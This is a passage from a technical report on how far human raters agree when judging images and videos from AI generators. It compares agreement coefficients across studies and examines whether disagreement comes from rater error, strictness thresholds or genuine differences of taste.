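Raters in these studies do quite different tasks, some of which are mainly about preference. The contractors who judged the HPDv2 test set ranked nine or ten images for each prompt. In Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024), *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, annotators saw two grids of eight images and chose the one they would rather show to colleagues preparing a presentation. For *GENFIG1* (2026), nine researchers ranked six candidate versions of a scientific paper's opening figure.

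Other tasks are closer to fact-checking. Annotators for *NegT2IBench* (2026) answered yes or no to statements about each image, including some about things the prompt had ruled out. Annotators for *TerraVis* (2026) looked for violations of how the real world works. Three projects cover motion and physics. In *MotionInsight* (Zhan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), annotators scored how one chosen object moves in a video. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tested whether a process such as a burning match carries on correctly while hidden from view. *TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested images and videos of people using tools, including tools unsuitable for the task.

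| Coefficient | What the raters did | Raters per item | Items | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Ranked images by preference | 10 | 15,300 pairs | 62–93%, depending on the generators | Wu and colleagues |
| Percentage agreement | Answered yes-no questions about partly hidden processes in videos | 3 | 180 videos | 66–91%, depending on the question | Ma and colleagues |
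| Fleiss' kappa | Compared two sets of images on a five-point scale | 3 | 4,500 comparisons | 0.33–0.58, depending on the prompts | Arabzadeh and colleagues |
| Fleiss' kappa | Checked statements about an image | 3 | 600 images | 0.72 | *NegT2IBench* |
| Weighted kappa | Chose the image that matched the prompt, or neither | 6 | 900 pairs | 0.65–0.71, depending on the subject | *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* |
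| Krippendorff's alpha | Scored images for realism | 3 | 800–5,348 images per prompt set | 0.13–0.41 | Otani and colleagues |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Scored the same images for match with the prompt | 3 | 800–5,348 images per prompt set | 0.19–0.48 | Otani and colleagues |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Scored images for consistency with the real world | 3 | 4,500 images | 0.51 and 0.69 | *TerraVis* |
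| Krippendorff's alpha | Chose the better of two videos on six criteria | 5 | 200 pairs | 0.18–0.45 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Scored videos on three criteria | Not stated | 30 videos in each of two trials | 0.78–0.92 | He and colleagues |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Scored the motion of an object | 3 | 6,879 videos | 0.68–0.80 | Zhan and colleagues |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Answered a checklist about tool use | At least 3 | 1,080 images and videos | 0.72 | Li and colleagues |
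| Gwet's AC1 | Judged whether an image contained a violation | 3 | 4,500 images | 0.56 and 0.60 | *TerraVis* |
| Kendall's tau | Ranked six figures | 2 or 3 | 106 papers | 0.50 | *GENFIG1* |
| Spearman correlation | Scored realism and visual quality | At least 3 | 1,080 images and videos | 0.68 | Li and colleagues |

The last two coefficients measure how similarly raters order the items. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.50 means the raters order 75% of pairs the same way.

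Different coefficients in the table are not comparable, and even two values of the same coefficient may differ because the studies used different raters. In a trial with 200 images, Otani and colleagues changed only which crowd workers could take part, and alpha for realism ranged from 0.11 to 0.53. Comparisons within a single study are therefore better evidence of why agreement varies.

### The size of the quality gap

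Raters agree most when one image is clearly better than the other, as the HPDv2 figures for Stable Diffusion 1.4 suggested. Wu and colleagues published agreement for every pairing of the nine generators in the HPDv2 test set, and for each generator against real photographs. The next table averages those figures, with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0, CogView2 and DALL·E 2 grouped as the stronger generators and the other five as the weaker ones. The grouping and averages are this report's own.

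| Comparison | Number of pairings | Range of agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stronger generators | 6 | 62–66% | 65% |
| Two weaker generators | 10 | 62–83% | 72% |
| A stronger and a weaker generator | 20 | 78–93% | 85% |
| A real photograph and a stronger generator | 4 | 66–71% | 68% |
| A real photograph and a weaker generator | 5 | 83–90% | 86% |

If chance agreement is 50%, the averages of 65% and 85% correspond to kappas of 0.30 and 0.70. Raters agreed least, at 61.6%, when comparing FuseDream with VQGAN+CLIP, two of the weaker systems, so poor images are not easier to judge in themselves.

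The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this pattern. If all raters chose independently, with the probabilities the formula gives, two of them would agree on 50% of pairs with equal scores, 61% of pairs with scores one point apart, 79% at two points and 91% at three. Low agreement on close pairs is therefore expected even from careful raters.

Arabzadeh and colleagues made a similar comparison in their study of image grids, testing two different systems, A and B, and a smaller version of B. On prompts written by users, all three annotators agreed on which system was better, or that there was no difference, in 52% of the comparisons between A and B and 34% of those between B and its smaller version.

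### What raters are asked to judge

Raters tend to agree on narrow questions about an image's content. In *NegT2IBench*, all three annotators gave the same answer for 84.9% of statements. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) treats the presence, number and position of objects as yes-or-no questions, and tests other formats for visual artifacts and artistic style.

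Even simple factual questions vary in difficulty. In *NegT2IBench*, kappa was 0.73 for statements that something is present and 0.60 for negated ones. The difference is larger in raw disagreement, since the published rates of unanimity imply that two annotators disagreed on about 8% of the affirmative statements and 20% of the negated ones.

Preferences leave more room for legitimate disagreement. The researchers who ranked figures for *GENFIG1* differed partly because some cared more about visual design and others about how much information a figure contained. Neither priority is a mistake. (A later section discusses how to tell differences of taste from rater error.)

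Studies differ on whether raters agree more about the match with the prompt or about quality. Otani and colleagues found higher alphas for the match than for realism on all three of their prompt sets, but two video projects found higher alphas for quality. Crowd workers who compared videos for Zhang and colleagues had an alpha of 0.45 for video quality, 0.37 for the match with the prompt, and 0.30 for personal preference. In the trials by He and colleagues, alpha was above 0.9 for visual quality and about 0.8 for the match.

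One likely reason is that judging the overall match between a video and its prompt is partly subjective. If one video omits an object and another gets the action wrong, raters must decide which failure matters more. The annotators for *NegT2IBench* avoided this problem by judging each element of the prompt separately.

Agreement on a factual question also doesn't guarantee correct answers. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, one image in each pair was correct but showed something unusual, such as a penguin for the prompt "bird". The other showed a more typical example but got one detail of the prompt wrong. The annotators agreed more about objects (kappa 0.69) than about people (0.65), but their majority chose the correct image in 82% of the pairs for objects and 86% of those for people.

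### Choices, ties and scales

Finer scales give raters more ways to disagree. The annotators who compared image grids could answer that one grid was much better or somewhat better than the other, or that the two were the same. When Arabzadeh and colleagues merged "much better" with "somewhat better", kappa on user prompts rose from 0.33 to 0.41 and the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 28.5% to 45.8%, so much of the disagreement had been about the size of the difference. On short photo captions, however, merging the grades barely changed kappa, which went from 0.57 to 0.56.

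Letting raters declare a tie can also lower agreement, as the previous section showed. Forcing a choice removes this kind of disagreement, but then a rater who sees no difference has to guess.

The wording of a scale also affects agreement. Otani and colleagues asked raters how well an image matched its description, first with vague labels such as "matches somehow" and then with more specific ones such as "has several minor discrepancies". Alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.26. For realism it rose from 0.18 to 0.39, but the labels may not explain the whole increase, because the researchers also replaced a general question about quality with one about whether the image looked like a real photo.

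Otani and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both consider comparisons easier and more consistent than absolute scores, but Otani's team chose scores, partly for the same reason as the Qwen team. The two teams' published alphas do not clearly favor either format. Alpha was 0.13 to 0.48 for Otani's scored images and 0.18 to 0.45 for Zhang's compared videos, but the projects differed in almost everything else. A direct test requires the same people to use each format. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* uses this design. For visual artifacts, its annotators both score images and mark the faulty areas with a brush.

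### Where the prompts come from

Arabzadeh and colleagues used prompts from three sources, with the same systems and the same question for each. The first source was captions from COCO, a collection of photographs with short descriptions. The second was longer descriptions of COCO photographs. The third was prompts from people trying out an image generator, such as "Origami cow flying over the moon".

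| Prompts | Average length | Kappa, five answers | Kappa, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short captions | 10 words | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Long descriptions | 43 words | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| User prompts | 12 words | 0.33 | 0.41 |

User prompts are about as long as the captions, so their length can't explain the low agreement on them. The researchers suggest that users ask for particular styles and moods, which annotators may interpret differently. The rate of ties fits this explanation. When annotators compared systems A and B, they declared a tie in 26% of comparisons for captions but only 12% for user prompts, so they saw a difference more often with user prompts even though they agreed less about which set was better.

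The researchers' choice of prompts may also have lowered agreement. They kept only user prompts for which both systems had received positive feedback from users. This probably removed many cases in which one system failed outright, which are the easiest for raters to agree on.

Other studies report lower agreement outside COCO. For *TerraVis*, alpha was 0.69 on COCO prompts and 0.51 on GenAI-Bench, a set of prompts that combine several requirements. Otani and colleagues found a larger drop between COCO captions and DrawBench, with alpha falling from 0.41 to 0.13 for realism and from 0.48 to 0.19 for the match with the prompt. DrawBench contains deliberately difficult prompts, some with rare words or misspellings.

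Otani and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of judging such images. But their COCO set also included 1,000 real photographs, and the DrawBench set had none. The photographs averaged 4.49 out of 5 for realism, while the best generator averaged 3.09. Including photographs that are so easy to recognise raises alpha, so the prompts probably account for only part of the drop.

### Motion, physics and reasoning in video

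Recent video studies show that people can agree fairly well about motion when the question is specific. Zhan and colleagues trained 21 annotators and gave each video to three of them. Agreement (alpha) was 0.80 on whether the object kept its identity and shape, 0.68 on whether it moved smoothly, and 0.74 on whether the motion was physically plausible.

These values partly reflect the choice of videos. About 17% of the dataset is real footage. On the test prompts, real videos averaged 4.81 out of 5 for physical plausibility, and the best generator, Sora 2, averaged 3.51. In FinePhyEval, which has only generated videos, alpha for physics was lower.

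Annotators agreed less about what had gone wrong. They could choose from 12 causes of failure, and on average 61% of the causes selected by either of two annotators were selected by both. Zhan and colleagues kept only the causes on which the annotators' lists overlapped. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it discards real faults that only one person noticed.

When raters judge physical reasoning, they can check the outcome. Li and colleagues asked generators to show, for example, what happens when someone tries to cut a carrot with a sponge. Nine computer science students then answered checklist questions, such as whether the tool was present and whether the object ended up in the right state. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.72. For open ratings of realism and visual quality, the average correlation between two annotators was 0.68. This correlation, like the consistency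 version of the ICC, ignores whether one annotator is stricter than another.

Ma and colleagues report less reassuring results. Three annotators watched videos in which a process, such as water filling a glass, was supposed to continue out of sight. The paper reports how often two annotators gave the same answer, and also a balanced figure, which averages the agreement on videos that one annotator accepts and on those that the same annotator rejects. This keeps a common answer from dominating the figure, and 0.5 means no agreement beyond chance. The last column doubles the balanced figure and subtracts one to give an approximate kappa. This conversion is not in the paper and assumes that the annotators say yes equally often.

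| Question | Same answer | Balanced figure | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the requested action happen? | 88.5% | 0.782 | 0.56 |
| Was the process properly hidden? | 65.9% | 0.668 | 0.34 |
| Did the process continue? | 74.7% | 0.623 | 0.25 |
| Was it physically plausible? | 72.2% | 0.645 | 0.29 |
| Did the scene stay coherent? | 91.1% | 0.629 | 0.26 |

The question about coherence has the highest percentage agreement but one of the lowest approximate kappas, which is another case of the prevalence paradox.

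Ma and colleagues argue that some of the disagreement comes from the task itself. Raters may differ on whether an odd movement violates physics or is just slow or imperfect, and on how much of an object must disappear before it counts as hidden. Raters who took more care would still disagree if they set different thresholds for failure.

This is plausible, and it would mean that some annotators consistently reject more videos than others, which a researcher could check from their individual answers. But annotators' thresholds also depend partly on the instructions. Otani and colleagues raised agreement on the match with the prompt by making the labels more specific, without changing the question, and a clearer definition of "hidden" could raise agreement here too. It is harder to write a rule for how implausible a splash has to look to count as a failure.

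### Whether agreement falls as generators improve

If nothing else changed, raters should agree less about preferences as generators improve, because the outputs would differ less in quality. In HPDv2, agreement works out at about 78% across all test pairs, but only 65% for pairs from the four stronger generators. Agreement in a dataset limited to the best current models might be closer to 65% than to 78%.

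Published results do not show such a decline over time. The alphas from 2026 in the main table range from 0.51 to 0.80, all higher than the 0.13 to 0.48 that Otani and colleagues reported in 2023. This is only weak evidence that people agree more about newer models, because the later studies asked narrower questions and some trained their raters.

Researchers also choose harder tests as models improve, which makes the differences between models visible again. In *TAILOR*'s tool-use tests, for example, human scores for physical realism averaged 4.5 out of 5 for the best image generator on ordinary tasks and 1.4 for the weakest on impossible tasks. Raters can agree about such failures even when both generators produce attractive pictures.

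Tuning often requires comparing two images from the same generator, but each pair in HPDv2 comes from two different sources. Images from one generator usually have a similar style and overall quality, which should lower agreement, but one may have an obvious fault that the other lacks, such as an extra finger, which could raise it. To find out how agreement changes, researchers would need the same panel to judge successive models on a fixed set of prompts, including pairs from a single model.

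## Telling rater error from differences of taste

A kappa of 0.25 can come from careless raters, from outputs that are hard to tell apart, from raters who set different thresholds, or from raters who have different tastes. The table gives an invented example of each. In all four, two raters agree on 62.5% of items and chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.25.

| Cause | How the raters behave | Agreement with each other | Agreement with their own earlier answers |
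|---|---|---|---|
| Careless clicks | Both prefer the same image in every pair, but each clicks the wrong one 25% of the time | 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Near-identical outputs | A quarter of the pairs have an obvious winner, and both raters guess on the rest | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Different thresholds | One rater flags half of the images as defective, and the other flags only the worst quarter of those | 0.125 + 0.5 = 62.5% | 100% |
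| Different tastes | On every pair, 75% of people firmly prefer one image and 25% firmly prefer the other | 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% | 100% |

The cause of a disagreement matters because the remedies differ. A developer can replace careless raters or define a defect more clearly, but neither will change what people like. The rows for careless clicks and different tastes use the same arithmetic, so one round of answers from two raters isn't enough to tell which of the two caused a disagreement.

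### Repeated judgments by the same rater

As the last column of the table suggests, researchers can test whether disagreement is stable by showing raters some of the same pairs again after a delay and comparing each rater's two answers. If raters contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, slips and guesses are enough to explain the disagreement. If they agree with themselves much more often than with each other, some of the disagreement is stable.

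A simple model puts numbers on this. Suppose each rater has a fixed preference on every pair but picks the other image by mistake with probability ε, independently each time. If chance agreement is 50%,

κ_self = (1 − 2ε)² and κ_between = (1 − 2ε)² × κ_stable,

where κ_stable is the kappa the raters would have if nobody slipped. Dividing the second by the first gives κ_stable. If kappa is 0.25 between raters and 0.50 between a rater's own two answers, κ_stable is 0.50. The raters slip about 15% of the time, and without slips they would still agree on only 75% of pairs. The model assumes that slips are equally likely on every pair, whereas real raters probably waver most on close ones.

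Medical researchers often measure both how well raters agree with themselves and how well they agree with each other. Al-Khawari, Athyal and colleagues (2010), in *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, had four radiologists classify the lung CT scans of 65 lupus patients as normal or abnormal. Each radiologist read the scans twice, at least six months apart, to limit the influence of the first reading on the second. The table shows each radiologist's self-agreement and their average agreement with the other three over both readings. The averages and the recalculated kappas are not in the paper.

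| Radiologist | Self-agreement, published kappa | Self-agreement, recalculated from the published counts | Average kappa with colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.34–0.41 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.61 |

By the published kappas, all four radiologists agreed with themselves more than with their colleagues on average, though the first only barely, which would mean that they differed partly in how they habitually read scans. But the published counts of matching readings imply lower self-agreement than those kappas. With the recalculated figures, only the fourth radiologist clearly agreed more with their own readings than with their colleagues', and inconsistency within each reader could explain most of the disagreement between readers. The study illustrates the method well but is weak evidence about the size of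 the stable differences.

There is little evidence from repeated ratings of generated images. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* reports a weighted kappa of 0.54 for a repeat after six months, but the repeat involved only one annotator, so there is no agreement between raters to compare it with. The annotator lowered some scores after noticing an implausible guide dog or a blindfold on second viewing. The second round was also shorter, which may have let the annotator pay more attention to each image. A rater's second answer can therefore be better than the first.

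*Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) had three evaluators each label three items twice. Eight of the nine repeats matched, but with so few repeats the 95% confidence interval for the match rate runs from about 57% to 98%. The evaluators were nearly as confident when they disagreed as when they agreed, averaging 4.0 out of 5 on items where they split and 4.2 on items where they all agreed. This fits differences in interpretation better than guessing, although careless people can also be confident.

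No published study appears to have had several raters blindly repeat a large number of choices between generated images. Such a study would need to hide the repeats among new pairs. It would also need to swap the left and right images when repeating a pair, because otherwise a rater who always clicks left would look perfectly consistent. The repeats would still measure reliability and not validity, since a rater who never notices extra fingers would miss them both times.

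### Strict and lenient raters

Repeat ratings also can't separate different thresholds from different tastes, since both are stable. Comparing how often each rater uses each answer is more helpful. If two raters differ only in strictness, the strict rater will flag every image the lenient rater flags, as in the invented example. If each flags many images that the other accepts, they are looking for different things or making mistakes.

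Professionals differ widely in how strict they are. For *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of designers' judgments of AI-generated graphic design, ten designers marked images as having no hallucination, a minor one or a major one, with "major" meaning something unrelated to the prompt. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.141 in one group of five designers and 0.165 in the other. Individual designers marked between 3% and 26% of images as major, and on more than half of the images the group split only between "none" and "minor". Much of this disagreement is probably about where a minor fault begins.

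Differences in strictness largely cancel out when raters choose the better of two outputs. The aesthetic experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* agreed more when comparing images than when scoring them. The correlation between one expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with scores. But allowing ties reintroduces thresholds, because each rater must decide how small a difference must be to count as a tie. Some of these experts never declared a tie, while one declared ties in 25.7% of comparisons.

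### Three tests on designers' rankings

Without repeated judgments, researchers can still look for patterns in a panel's votes. Zhu and colleagues propose three tests of whether a panel's rankings contain more than random answers. Two panels of five professional designers compared pairs of designs from FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite. The first panel judged aesthetics and the second judged how well the designs followed a description. Together they covered nine criteria, with 80 prompts for each. The researchers then converted each designer's choices into a ranking.

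The first test uses Kendall's τ, which is (C − D) / 6 for two designers who order C of the six pairs of designs the same way and D differently. T is the average of τ over the ten pairs of designers. T is 1 if all five rankings are identical and averages 0 if the designers rank at random.

The second test measures the strength of the majority on each pair of designs. If k of the five designers prefer the first design, majority strength is

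p_max = max(k, 5 − k) / 5,

which is 1.0 for a 5–0 split, 0.8 for 4–1 and 0.6 for 3–2. For random rankings the average is 0.6875. (Zhu and colleagues list 0.625, which is actually the probability of a 3–2 split.)

The third test looks for Condorcet cycles, in which the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose five designers rank three designs. Two rank them A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and one ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by 3–2, B beats C by 4–1, and C beats A by 3–2, although each designer is consistent. With five random rankings of four designs, a cycle occurs 21.1% of the time.

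A small invented panel shows how the tests work.

| Designer | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, B, D |
| 2 | B, A, C, D |
| 3 | A, B, D, C |
| 4 | B, C, A, D |
| 5 | A, D, C, B |

All five designers put A above D. They split 4–1 for A over C and for B over D, and 3–2 for A over B, B over C and C over D. A 5–0 split adds 1 to the sum for T, a 4–1 split adds 0.2 and a 3–2 split subtracts 0.2, so

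T = (1 + 2 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.2) / 6 = 0.13.

Average majority strength is (1.0 + 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6) / 6 = 0.73. The majority's order is A, B, C, D, so there is no cycle. No two of these designers gave the same ranking, yet the panel is typical of *TASTE*, where the median T was 0.13 for six of the nine criteria.

The next table gives the results for all nine criteria. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew random panels of the same size from existing data on sushi, films and generated images. The images came from the four best generators in the HPDv2 test set.

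| Rankings | Mean τ | Mean majority strength | Prompts or samples with a cycle | Cycles significantly rarer than chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics: overall preference | 0.159 | 0.744 | 15.0% | No |
| Aesthetics: mood and tone | 0.147 | 0.737 | 12.5% | No |
| Aesthetics: visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 0.734 | 8.7% | Yes |
| Aesthetics: color harmony | 0.103 | 0.723 | 13.8% | No |
| Aesthetics: typographic craft | 0.119 | 0.733 | 7.5% | Yes |
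| Description: overall preference | 0.163 | 0.745 | 15.0% | No |
| Description: color accuracy | 0.144 | 0.741 | 11.3% | Yes |
| Description: spatial accuracy | 0.182 | 0.750 | 15.0% | No |
| Description: correct text | 0.224 | 0.767 | 6.2% | Yes |
| Sushi | 0.144 | 0.739 | 10.7% | – |
| Films | 0.216 | 0.764 | 14.6% | – |
| HPDv2, four best generators | 0.302 | 0.790 | 6.0% | – |
| Random rankings | 0 | 0.688 | 21.1% | – |

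The designers agreed more than random raters would on every criterion. They agreed most on whether the requested text appeared correctly, which is close to a factual question, and least on color harmony. Across the nine criteria, 17% of the pairs split 5–0, 36% split 4–1 and 47% split 3–2. Random voting would produce about 6%, 31% and 63%.

The agreement is still weak. Chance agreement on a pair is 50%, so mean τ can be read as a kappa. The average of 0.15 means that two designers put about 58% of pairs in the same order, compared with 65% for the HPDv2 images. The first two tests also overlap more than one would expect from their formulas, because both depend only on the vote splits.

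The comparison with sushi and films needs care because τ, like the other coefficients, depends on how much the items differ in quality. The reference panels also changed with every sample. In each half of *TASTE*, the same five designers judged every prompt, so one unusual designer could lower agreement throughout.

### Why low cycle rates don't rule out factions

Zhu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the cycles, arguing that factions with incompatible tastes among the designers would produce more cycles than random rankings do. All nine rates are below the random rate, so they rule out factions and conclude that the designers share a weak common order, with individual noise added.

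Five of the nine criteria do not differ significantly from chance on this test, but this is a minor problem because a test with only 80 prompts per criterion often misses a real difference. Pooling the published rates gives 84 cycles in 720 prompts (11.7%), while random rankings would give about 152. This pooled count, which is not in the paper, makes it very implausible that the answers were random.

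Ruling out random answers does not rule out factions, however. Suppose five designers form two factions, each with its own fixed ranking. One faction must have at least three members, so the majority choice on every pair follows that faction's ranking. The cycle rate is therefore zero, however much the two factions disagree. With five designers, cycles require at least three different rankings.

Voting theory suggests the same. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, proved that, for three options and very large groups, uniformly random rankings produce more cycles than any other distribution of preferences, unless the population's own majority preferences already form a cycle. They conjecture the same for more options. The theorem doesn't cover panels of five, and Tsetlin and colleagues show that some populations produce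 more cycles in small samples. Still, the theorem suggests that many kinds of departure from randomness, including many kinds of faction, would lower the cycle rate.

The test is weak because a low cycle rate can occur even when tastes differ a great deal, as the sushi data show. People presumably disagree about sushi mostly because they like different things, rather than because they make mistakes. Yet the cycle rate for sushi is 10.7%, slightly below the average for the designers.

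*TASTE* contains one hint of a stable difference between raters. In each panel, one designer disagreed most with the others. This designer was in the pair with the lowest agreement on all five criteria in the aesthetics panel, and on three of four in the other panel. These outliers may have been less careful or had unusual taste. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving the outliers' answers less weight or collecting a second round of annotation. The second round would be more informative, because repeated judgments could show which explanation is right.

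Zhu and colleagues also found no cycles within any designer's own choices across 3,600 rankings, but this may not rule out careless clicking. Clicking at random on all six pairs would avoid a cycle in only 24 of the 64 possible patterns, or 37.5%. But even careful people contradict themselves on close calls, so a complete absence of cycles is surprising. The designers kept comparing until their ranking was settled, and the interface may have removed contradictions along the way.

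### Predicting one designer's choices

Stable taste should be predictable. If a designer consistently prefers dark screens, a model trained on that designer's past choices should predict new ones better than a model trained on everyone's. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) tested this with 20 designers who all judged the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the screens by writing code from text descriptions. For each pair, designers rated one screen as better or much better than the other, with no option for a tie.

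Pairs of designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time on average, and both Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha were 0.248. When the strength of the preference had to match as well, alpha fell to 0.104. Part of the drop comes from designers having different thresholds for a strong preference. The share of answers using the milder "better" ranged from 6% to 99.5% across designers.

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, report the same number of screens, pairs and judgments and the same agreement figures as *DesignPref*, so this is evidently the same dataset, not a replication. *DesignPref* describes the participants as professional designers with at least a year of experience, but the later paper describes them as ranging from students who had taken an introductory course to people with design-related jobs. Some of the disagreement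 among participants may therefore reflect differences in training.

The vote splits imply that the designers' disagreement was concentrated on particular pairs, as it would be if those screens were equally good or appealed to different tastes. If the designers had all shared the same preferences but made random mistakes on 25% of their choices, which would produce the observed agreement, about 4% of the pairs (24 of 600) would have split 10–10 or 11–9. At least 106 did. This calculation is not in either paper. Agreement also varied by type of screen, from 72% for forms to 54–57% for login, camera and media player screens.

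To test whether the disagreement reflected personal taste, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned UIClip, a model that scores interface designs. They trained one version on a single designer's choices and another on all 20 designers' choices, which provided 20 times as much data. They also gave language models examples of earlier choices, either from the designer in question or averaged over all the designers. They measured accuracy as the share of a designer's unseen choices that the model predicted correctly.

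| Model | With one designer's choices | With all designers' choices | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIClip | 60.16% | 57.45% | 55.07% |
| GPT-5 | 58.89% | 57.62% | 57.70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.53% | 56.15% | 53.65% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 56.83% | 55.78% | 55.36% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 56.20% | 54.78% | 54.82% |

Personal examples gave higher accuracy in all five comparisons, which is evidence that the designers' differences were partly stable. But the advantage was small, at 2.7 percentage points for UIClip and between 0.4 and 1.4 points for the others. Each accuracy was measured on 2,400 test choices. If the two UIClip versions gave different predictions for 40% of them, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would extend about 2.5 points either way, or somewhat more because the designers all judged the same test pairs. UIClip's gain also depended on training the model on how strong each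 preference was. Without that information, the personal version scored 57.24%, slightly below the pooled version that had it.

The later paper weakens the case against pooling. Its predictor finds similar pairs in the dataset and combines other people's choices on them. Without any information about the person whose choices it was predicting, it was correct 61.12% of the time, more often than the personal UIClip models in *DesignPref*. Giving it eight of that person's choices raised this to 62.05%. A better way of using pooled data therefore mattered at least as much as personal data, although the two papers may have used different test pairs.

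Even these predictors missed much of what the designers had in common. The published rates imply that an individual's choice matched the panel's majority about 70% of the time. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would therefore beat all of the models above without using any information about individual taste. The 70% figure is slightly inflated because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

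### The designers' reasons

Peng and colleagues also asked the designers to explain themselves. Thirteen of them wrote 1,378 explanations for their choices on the 106 contested pairs, and GPT-5 grouped the explanations into themes. Designers disagreed about

- how much information a screen should show at once
- light or dark color schemes, and how serious or expressive a screen should feel
- photographs and decoration or a plainer layout
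- one prominent button or a wider choice of features.

These are recognizable differences of taste. For example, the panel split between a light and a dark version of an upgrade screen. But people can invent reasons for careless choices, so a plausible explanation is limited evidence that a rater chose carefully.

Evidence that a disagreement reflects taste is more persuasive if a designer's reasons recur. The 2026 paper splits the prompts into random halves and checks whether each designer leaned the same way in both. The correlations were 0.92 for stressing readability or visual polish, 0.84 for simplicity or completeness, 0.68 for liking or disliking imagery and 0.53 for light or dark colors. The two highest correlations are based on which concepts designers wrote about, so they could partly reflect habits of wording. The imagery and color correlations are based on what designers preferred,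 but they come from only about 11 and 7 people.

Designers could change their answers while writing the explanations, and they kept 92.7%. If they had guessed the first time and then answered afresh, only about half their answers would have matched. But they could see their first answers and had to justify them, so this was not a blind repeat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some people changed their choices on repeated or similar comparisons, but neither paper measures how often designers would contradict themselves without seeing their first answers.

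### Shared and private taste

Psychologists who study aesthetics distinguish private taste, a person's stable individual preferences, from shared taste, the preferences most people have in common. In the intraclass correlation, shared taste corresponds to V_item. If each rater scores each item only once, private taste ends up in V_rest, mixed with noise that changes from one occasion to the next, so variance studies need repeated ratings to separate the two. *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025) describes earlier research in which the estimated shares of variance due to image, observer and their combination became stable only with repeated measurements.

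Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues (2026), in *XPASS-Vis*, collected the data needed to separate rater error from taste, using artworks, fashion photographs and landscape videos, none of them generated by a model. Each of 129 annotators scored about 650 items from 1 to 7, including 12 in each category that appeared twice. The correlation between a person's two scores estimates the shared and private parts of taste together, and the ICC between people estimates the shared part alone. Subtracting the ICC from the correlation gives a rough estimate of the private part, which the paper does not report.

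| Items | Correlation between a person's two scores | ICC between people | Shared taste | Private taste | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 0.57 | 0.24 | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| Fashion photographs | 0.58 | 0.19 | 19% | 39% | 42% |
| Landscape videos | 0.59 | 0.23 | 23% | 36% | 41% |

Private taste and noise each account for more of the variation than shared taste does. The private share is somewhat too high, because differences in strictness lower the ICC. The noise share might have been larger if Hayashi and colleagues had not excluded 16 of the original 145 annotators for inconsistent, nearly constant or very fast answers. The annotators also completed the task within two weeks and may have remembered some of their first scores, which would make them look more consistent.

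The balance between shared and private taste depends on the subject. *Beautiful secrets* (2022) reviews studies in which shared taste explained about a third of the variation in ratings of natural landscapes and a fifth for the exteriors of buildings. It also describes an experiment in which the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.46 for real-world images and 0.20 for abstract ones. It is unclear where generated images would fall. Two outputs from the same prompt usually show the same subject, which removes one source of differences in taste, but they may also be closer in quality, which leaves less for people to agree on.

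This research helps reconcile *TASTE* with *DesignPref*. Zhu and colleagues recommend a single model trained on everyone's votes in *TASTE* because they see no separate groups of raters, while Peng and colleagues recommend personal models in *DesignPref*. Yet the *DesignPref* participants agreed more than the *TASTE* designers did, with a kappa of 0.25 compared with about 0.15. The conclusions differ mainly because *TASTE* looked for separate groups and *DesignPref* looked for differences between individuals, which can exist even when people don't fall into groups.

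Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, found this pattern in ratings of artworks. The analysis covers ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters and compares several models of how people differ. For faces, people mostly valued the same features but gave them different weights. For artworks, preferences ranged continuously from figurative to abstract, and 28% of raters preferred the opposite end from the population as a whole, with no gap separating them from everyone else. The proportion was much smaller when another group rated some of the same artworks, so the 28% applies only to the first group.

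A continuous spread of this kind need not cause cycles. If raters differed only in how much they liked or disliked abstraction, each would rank four artworks in the same order or the reverse order, and the majority of any panel of five would share one of those two orders. The *TASTE* designers could therefore have stable and even opposite tastes and still pass the cycle test. It is unknown how much of their disagreement was taste and how much was error, because none of them ranked the same designs twice.

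## ROC analysis of raters, with and without a right answer

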